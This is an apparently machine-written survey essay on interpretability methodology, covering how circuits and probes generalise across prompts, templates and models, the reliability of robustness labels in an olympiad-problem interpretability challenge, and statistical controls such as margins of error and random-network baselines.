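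In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Yihuai Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for a general difference between recall and reasoning. They compared activations on questions that mainly require reasoning with those on questions that mainly require remembered facts, and found a direction that separates the two. Steering along this direction changed how well models did on reasoning tasks. But the questions also differ in subject and wording, so the direction may partly represent whether a question looks mathematical. The two versions of the cookie problem would be a stricter test. If a model has memorised the original, its activations should be closer to the memory side on the 16-person version than on the 32-person version.

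In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) examined models' weights using curvature, which describes how sharply a model's errors increase when its weights shift in a given direction. Averaged over a large body of text, curvature is high for directions that many texts rely on and low for a direction that serves one memorised passage, since that direction hardly affects the other texts. When the team removed low-curvature components from the weights, the models recited much less memorised text. Their logical reasoning largely survived, but arithmetic and factual recall got worse.

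Recall and calculation are hard to separate because calculation can require recall. Someone who works out 4 × 2 × 12 / 32 on paper also recalls that 4 × 2 is 8. A model may likewise need stored number facts to calculate an answer it has never seen, so an intervention that damages memory can also damage calculation.

For practical purposes, it may be enough to predict when a model will fail. Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, using tasks such as symbol manipulation and factual recall. They checked whether a model had computed the variables used by its mechanism for the task. On unfamiliar kinds of input, this check predicted whether answers were correct better than features with no known causal role did. The method requires a known mechanism, and nobody has found one for olympiad mathematics.

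### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

A 2026 competition gave entrants olympiad problems and a model that answers them correctly, and asked them to predict from the model's internals whether its success on each problem would survive changes to that problem. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 180 problems, 150 for training and 30 for testing. They come from AIME, the Japanese Mathematical Olympiad and the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for AI systems. Half had never appeared online, which greatly reduces the risk that models saw them in training.

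Mathematicians wrote the solution to each problem as a short program, so new numbers automatically produce a new answer. One problem gives the three sides of a triangle ABC. Point X is on CA, and BX bisects the angle at B. A circle passes through A, B and X, and Y is the other point on the circle that is as far from C as X is. Line XY meets BC at E. The task is to write BE as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give m + n. The table shows the program's steps for two sets of side lengths that meet its constraints.

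| Step | BC = 108, CA = 126, AB = 39 | BC = 60, CA = 70, AB = 24 |
|---|---|---|
| CX = BC × CA / (BC + AB) | 648/7 | 50 |
| CX × CA | 11,664 | 3,500 |
| Distance from C to the circle's second intersection with line BC | 108 | 58⅓ |
| BE | 702/49 | 660/71 |
| m + n | 751 | 731 |

In the first triangle, the second intersection is B, so the circle is tangent to BC. A solver can use this tangency as a shortcut, but it doesn't hold in the second triangle. A model that found CX correctly there and then assumed tangency would get BE = 55/6 and answer 61. The intermediate results can also serve as labels for probes if the model uses these steps.

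The organisers test models with seven kinds of alterations. Five change the surface of a problem by rewording it, renaming its variables, moving it to a different setting, adding irrelevant information or adding typos. The other two, which need a mathematician, are a misleading edit that keeps the answer the same and an edit that makes the problem impossible to solve, for example by removing a premise. In their examples, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the triangle problem fell from 100% to 60% after rewording, and Qwen3.5's accuracy on another problem fell from 100% to 10% when no solution existed.

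### How reliable are the labels?

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), an entrant's report, gives the rule behind the published labels. A model must solve the original problem in every attempt. Its success counts as robust if no kind of alteration lowers its accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and as spurious if any kind lowers it by at least 25. Cases in between get no label.

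Because one bad result is enough, chance can produce a spurious label. The drops in the organisers' examples are all multiples of 10 points, which would fit ten attempts per version. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on the original and on all seven kinds of alterations, and it happens to get the original right ten times out of ten. For each kind of alteration, it has a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer right. The chance of this happening at least once is

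1 − 0.93⁷ ≈ 0.40

The model has only a 12% chance of getting at least nine right every time and so being labelled robust. It is more than three times as likely to be labelled spurious, even though the alterations have no effect on it. Repeating the attempts for borderline cases would reduce this mislabelling.

The labels also depend heavily on impossible versions of the problems. Ishraq and colleagues found that these produced the decisive drop in 43% of cases in the organisers' olympiad sample, compared with 10% or less for surface changes, though the estimate rests on seven problems. In their own test with 164 contest problems that contained a contradiction, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts, and gave the original answer in 44% of them. The model may have recalled that answer, or solved the problem from the other premises without detecting the contradiction.

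There is some evidence that familiarity contributes to missed contradictions. A problem is familiar to the extent that the model assigns its tokens a high average probability. Qwen3.5-4B detected 23% of contradictions in the most familiar fifth of problems and 39% in the least familiar fifth. Among problems of similar length, the association was weaker and could have been due to chance, so length explains part of it.

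### Can internals predict robustness?

The organisers published two baselines for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy. A probe on the prompt's last token reached 58%, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it writes its reasoning trace reached 69%. The stated margins of error are 7.5 and 10 points, respectively.

The probe's 58% accuracy comes from its best layer. Ishraq and colleagues report an average of 50.1% across layers, and 55.2% when the layer is chosen without looking at the test data. With 100 test cases, a useless probe's accuracy has a standard error of 5 points, so the best of 37 independent layers would score about 60% by chance. The effect is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers are similar.

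Ishraq and colleagues tried to predict difficulty instead. They had Qwen3.5-4B solve 497 other competition problems and recorded how many tokens it wrote for each. Then they trained probes to predict this length from each model's activations on the problem text and classified a success as robust if the predicted length was short.

| Method | Small models, hidden cases (14) | All models, hidden cases (21) | Small models, published cases (34) |
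|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction every time for a given model | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Length of the problem text | Not reported | 12 | 24 |
| Difficulty probe | 10 | 14 | 28 |

The gains on hidden cases were one and two correct predictions, which is weak evidence. The gain was larger on the published cases, but the team had used those cases to decide that easy problems should count as robust. On 137 labelled MATH problems, the harder problems were more often robust instead.

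The activations may not be necessary either. A classifier that used only the words of the problem ranked the published cases almost as well as the probe did (0.87 against 0.88, where chance is 0.5). The probe was better at predicting difficulty on new problems, so it uses some information that word counts don't contain. But when the researchers pushed Qwen's activations along the probe's direction in one layer, the length of its reasoning didn't change. They tested only one strength, so a larger push might have had an effect.

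A more basic difficulty is that the labels hardly vary between models. In all 20 cases where two of the four small models had a label for the same published problem, the labels agreed. The released data therefore can't show whether a method distinguishes a model that reasons well about a problem from one that doesn't. An earlier plan on the contest's website, Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, was to rank entrants by how well they picked the robust model from a pair. That ranking would have tested this ability directly, but it requires problems on which two models get different labels.

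These questions are harder to settle because few cases are labelled. The organisers had planned about 1,200 training cases from 150 problems and at least eight models, but the split that Ishraq and colleagues used has 71 labelled cases from 36 problems. The final ranking, on new problems, was due on 1 December 2026, but no results appear to have been published by 5 December.

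## When do findings from one set of problems hold for the whole task?

In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described what they called an interpretability illusion in BERT, an early language model from Google. They took a single neuron, collected the sentences that activated it most and looked for a common theme. The top sentences from one collection of texts often shared a clear theme, but the same neuron's top sentences from another collection shared a different one. Anyone who had looked at only one collection would have confidently mislabeled the neuron.

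*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as one case of a wider problem, in which an explanation fits the data at hand but doesn't match the model's computation. Circuits carry the same risk because researchers usually find a circuit using prompts from one or a few templates, then call it the model's circuit for the whole task.

### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested a mixture of additions and entity-binding questions. Their results show what researchers can miss by finding only one circuit per dataset. The table gives the faithfulness of three circuits in Llama-3.1 8B, each made of the top 5% of the model's connections.

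| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits each fail on the other task's prompts, so Llama presumably handles the two tasks differently. Yet the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone. Of its connections, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither, so it is mostly a merger of the two. High faithfulness therefore doesn't establish that the prompts in a dataset share a mechanism.

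### Variants of the same task

A model may process prompts differently even when they nominally belong to the same task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition, and sequence completion, in which the model continues a sequence it has already seen. The variants change a task's complexity (three people instead of two), its syntax (passive instead of active), or its subject matter (single letters instead of names).

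The team found a circuit for each variant and tested it on prompts from another variant of the same task. They counted the test as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than their estimate of the noise. They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models.

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
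| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 32% of the 136 pairs transferred both ways, but 101 of the 136 come from entity binding, which dominates the total much as years dominate SOCRATES. The four tasks' own rates average about 50% and range from 14% for IOI to 100% for sequence completion, so it makes little sense to speak of a general rate at which circuits transfer.

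Some circuits work much less well on other questions from the same task. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list has a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits also overlap less as the positions get further apart. The number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that at least one of them contains, falls from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. A dataset that always asked about the first object would produce a circuit that scores well on that dataset but explains little about how the model answers questions about later objects.

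When findings transfer from a harder variant of a task to an easier one but not the other way, the mechanism for the harder variant may include everything the easier one needs, or the two mechanisms may overlap only in part. In Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but not the reverse, which fits the first explanation.

The noise estimate measures how much a circuit's score varies with the test prompts, but it doesn't account for the different circuits the method can find when given new samples of prompts. Some of the narrower failures may come from this change of circuit rather than from the variants.

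### Sorting the prompts first

To avoid merging mechanisms, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. For each prompt, they score every connection and keep the smallest set that makes up 99% of the total score. They then group prompts with similar sets and find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

When the method was applied to mixtures of different tasks, no group contained prompts from more than one task. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that had transferred in neither direction. All of the IOI prompts and 87 to 99% of the entity-binding prompts ended up in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for a random split. The groups' circuits clearly covered different variants in four of these pairs and showed weaker signs of doing so in a fifth. Random groups showed such a difference in two of the seven pairs.

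On the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. For variants of a single task, the team also set the number of groups in advance, which a researcher with an ordinary dataset wouldn't know. The team offers the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, and this evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

### Templates with almost no circuit in common

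In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) doubt that researchers can find a complete circuit for a task at all. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 Small matches a verb to a singular or plural subject. The prompts' templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Circuits also depended on the template in IOI, in a number-comparison task, and in a second small model, Pythia-160M.

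People can phrase a task in countless ways, so a circuit that covers every template may be impossible to find. Wu and colleagues also tested sparse models, which other researchers had trained with few non-zero weights to obtain smaller circuits. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in the sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks, so it's unclear whether sparsity merged the mechanisms for a single task.

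Some variation between circuits comes from the method used to find them. Attribution patching with integrated gradients multiplies the total change in an activation by the average slope along the path between two prompts. Wu and colleagues multiply each slope by the change that happens in that step:

score = Σₖ (∂m/∂a)ₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

For example, suppose an activation a rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays at 1, while the slope of the output m is 3 in the first step and 0 in the second. The output rises by 3. The new score is 3 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 3, but the old one is 1 × (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. With the new score, circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as before. The team also used the new score to compare templates, so the old method's errors can't explain the split into two groups.

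Faithfulness on a single prompt is an especially poor guide because the ratio becomes unreliable when the full model's response is weak. For one prompt, a circuit with 31 connections was 0.27 away from perfect faithfulness, and a larger circuit was about 80 away.

### Different circuits that do the same work

Circuits with little overlap may still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy sequences of unrelated words. The prompt has the form A B C D … A B C, and the model should continue with D. The researchers changed only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They found three circuits for each condition in each model, or 75 in all.

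The circuits' connections showed some signs of specialisation. Two circuits from the same band overlapped more than two from different bands, and in the four larger models, circuits for rare words contained more connections. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the overlap was only slightly higher within a band (0.385) than between bands (0.366), so most of the variation came from repeating the search on new prompts.

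To test whether the differences mattered, the team started from the connections common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band. Accuracy on the other bands rose 81 to 97% as much as on that band, depending on the model, whereas connections that serve one band should mainly raise accuracy on that band. The team also replaced the activation at the last token with one from another band. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both activations came from the same band.

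Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation. A model often has several routes that could each perform the task, and a search that removes connections one by one keeps only some of them. Small differences between prompts can determine which ones it keeps.

Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. This can make a very incomplete circuit look nearly complete. For the core common to all conditions, it raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections.

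The copying task also shows that one-way transfer can arise without separate mechanisms. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on common words, while circuits for the two more common bands reached 72% on rare words. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of what the common-word circuits used. This size difference doesn't directly explain the 86 one-way pairs that Rai and colleagues found, because their circuits were all the same size. But a harder variant may need more connections than a fixed limit allows.

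### The IOI circuit on prompts that should defeat it

Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained IOI in GPT-2 Small by a simple rule: find the names, remove any that occurs twice and output the name that remains. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues wrote prompts on which this rule can't work. One kind adds "Mary was happy" after the first clause, so that both Mary and John occur twice. Another also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary occurs three times.

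The table shows the logit for Mary minus the logit for John, in both the model and the original circuit. Faithfulness here is the circuit's difference divided by the model's.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit succeeds on prompts where the rule predicts failure, and it outperforms the full model on them. Nainani and colleagues traced this success to the testing procedure, which replaces the activation on every path outside the circuit with an average. The heads that detect repeated names then receive information about only one repeated name, the second John. The circuit can therefore suppress only John, which is always correct. In the full model, a head that suppresses names divides its attention between the second John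 and the second Mary.

So the high scores are not evidence that GPT-2 Small uses one mechanism for all three kinds of prompt. The new circuits the team found for the altered prompts are better evidence, because they include every head of the original circuit and their connections overlap with the original's by 92% and 85%. This shows that the model reuses the same parts, although a part may function differently on different prompts. Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gabriel Franco and colleagues in which the same IOI head carries different signals in different templates.

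### Telling one mechanism from several

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of why overlap between circuits can't settle whether a network computes its output in the same way each time. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one node is 1. A circuit with only node A reproduces the output perfectly when B is fixed at 0, and a circuit with only node B does so when A is fixed at 0. The circuits don't overlap, yet the network computes its output in the same way every time. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't help, because the two are the same size.

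A different intervention distinguishes the circuits. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit with only node B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only node A in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result.

In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, so a method also needs testing on a case with a known answer. Makou and colleagues created such a case by training ten small transformers on prompts whose first token selects one of two rules. One rule is to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. The other is to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling attention heads damaged only the copying and disabling perceptrons damaged only the recall, which confirmed that the rules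 depend on different parts of the model.

The table compares these six models with the largest Pythia model on the copying task. The last row shows how much connections specific to one condition raise accuracy on other conditions, relative to how much they raise it on that condition.

| Measure | Frequency bands | Two known rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of circuits from the same condition | 0.39 | 0.79 |
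| Overlap of circuits from different conditions | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Relative gain on other conditions | 97% | −6% |

If a model uses the same mechanism for two sets of prompts, a circuit found on one set should work on the other about as well as a circuit found on that other set, and activations should be interchangeable between the sets. If the model uses separate mechanisms, neither set's circuit should work on the other set, and connections specific to one set should help only on that set.

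By this standard, the strongest evidence for several mechanisms within a task is the seven pairs in which Rai and colleagues saw no transfer in either direction. Wu and colleagues found a more dramatic split between templates, but their evidence is mainly about overlap. They describe one prompt, though, on which a circuit from another prompt had the opposite of its intended effect, encouraging singular verbs instead of plural ones.

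The findings may conflict less than the titles suggest. Makou and colleagues changed the words within a fixed template, while the other two teams changed the sentences. Makou and colleagues saw broad transfer again when they changed the words in subject–verb agreement problems. A model could easily use the same mechanism for rare and common words but a different one for another sentence structure. Makou and colleagues also treat a connection as the same wherever in the prompt it operates, so they could miss differences between positions. The entity-binding test in which the score fell to 0.27 changed position.

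### From one model to others

A finding that holds for every variant of a task may still hold for only one model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways mechanisms in two models may correspond: what the parts do, where they are, when they develop during training, how they interact with other parts, and how their weights or activations are arranged. He tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, each trained with nine random seeds. The heads emerged at about the same time in all the models, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied considerably more. A claim about what such a head does, or when it forms,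 is therefore more likely to hold in other models than a claim about its layer and head number.

### Problems with faulty answers

Faulty problems can make a circuit or probe look wrong even if it would transfer well. GSM8K contains some incorrect reference answers and more problems that a careful reader could interpret in two ways. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that less than 2% of the dataset had serious errors, but later checks with broader criteria changed a larger share of the problems.

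In 2025, researchers at MIT released GSM8K-Platinum, a revision of the 1,319-problem GSM8K test set. They inspected the problems that at least one of several strong models got wrong, corrected the wrong answers and removed the ambiguous problems. This left 1,209 problems, a reduction of about 8%, which is close to the share of English problems that MGSM-Rev2 changed (22 of 250). Both revisions started from problems that models got wrong, so both may have missed faults in the remaining problems.

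Wrong answers in a dataset limit what an experiment can show. If 5% of the labels for a probe are wrong, a probe that reads the model's result perfectly will score only about 95%. A researcher may then search the model for the cause of the missing 5%.

A wrong reference answer can still help detect whether a model saw the answer in training. A model that works out the problem should arrive at a different answer, so an exact match suggests that it saw the reference answer. This evidence is weaker if people and models often make the same mistake.

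### Keeping only the problems a model solves

Many circuit studies discard every problem the model gets wrong. This removes many faulty problems and gives the researcher a correct answer to trace, but it changes which mechanisms the dataset covers.

Suppose a model handles half of 1,000 prompts by a reliable method that works 95% of the time, and the other half by a rough heuristic that works 40% of the time. Keeping only the prompts the model answers correctly leaves 475 from the first half and 200 from the second. The model used the reliable method on about 70% of the remaining prompts, so a circuit averaged over them will mostly reflect that method. The heuristic causes 300 of the model's 325 errors, but a study of the remaining prompts will understate its role.

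Keeping only the questions a model answers correctly also keeps its lucky guesses. If a model solves 40% of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest at random, it gets about 70% right, and 43% of those correct answers (30 out of 70) are lucky guesses. Asking each question again in a reversed form, and keeping only the pairs in which both answers are right, would remove about half of the lucky guesses.

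Keeping only the problems a model solves also makes it harder to compare models. If researchers keep each model's own successes, the stronger model's set will contain harder problems. Using only problems that both models solve gives them the same set, but most of those problems are easy. A better approach is to keep the failures as a separate group. Biran and colleagues did this with two-hop questions, which let them see that models often retrieve the bridge entity even when their final answer is wrong.

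### How many problems are enough?

A score on a sample of problems is an estimate of the score on all problems of that kind. For a model with true accuracy p and a sample of n independent problems, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/30), or 18 percentage points, for the 30 problems of one year's AIME, and 4.4 points for the 500 problems of MATH-500.

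| Number of problems | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points | ±11 points |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±4 points |
| 500 | ±4 points | ±3 points |

A comparison of two models on the same problems depends only on the problems where their results differ. Suppose two models get the same result on 24 of 30 problems, and of the other six, one model solves five and the other solves one. The first model's score is 13 percentage points higher. But if the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen 22% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a difference.

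Problems from the same template provide less information than independent ones. If each template supplies m prompts, and results within a template have a correlation of ρ, then n prompts are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 200 prompts from ten templates are worth about 19, and the margin at 50% accuracy grows from 7 to 22 points. Generating 2,000 prompts from the same ten templates would raise the effective number only to 20. A study that wants to say something about a whole task therefore gains much more from new templates than from new names and numbers.

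### Would a random network give the same result?

Even a large and varied set of problems can't guarantee that the method detects something the model has learned. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found regions whose signals seemed to predict the people's emotions. They had run a large number of statistical tests without correcting for that number, as many brain-imaging studies did at the time.

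*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the lesson to neural networks and separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the sample, the random seed or the settings | New prompts from the same template give a different circuit |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | A linear method looks for a carry that the model stores in a non-linear form |
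| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Node A alone and node B alone both reproduce the output |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and draws a conclusion about another | A probe recovers a number, and the researcher concludes that the model calculated it |

Collecting more problems of the same kind reduces estimation error but does not fix the other three failures. The paper describes non-identifiability as the most fundamental of the four and recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

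For claims that go beyond the measurement, a comparison with random networks can help. Researchers run the same analysis on B networks that have the model's architecture but random weights, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, which just meets the usual 5% threshold.

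In one test, probes used BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but the trained model's results were not statistically distinguishable from those of 100 random versions at any layer. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only BERT's middle layers beat the random versions. In both cases, the tokens reveal much of the answer, and enough of that information passes through random layers for a probe to find it.

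In a third test, researchers checked whether Pythia-160M represents where places are in the world. They kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and randomised everything after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and about 38% remained after the random layers. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what the embeddings contain. But this improvement was far smaller than the improvement over guessing.

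Studies of arithmetic need the same control. In a random network, the activation at the end of "27 + 64" can still depend on both numbers, so a flexible probe might recover the sum even though the network can't add. The probe should do better on the trained model, but that alone doesn't show that the model adds, since the model could just be representing the two numbers more clearly.
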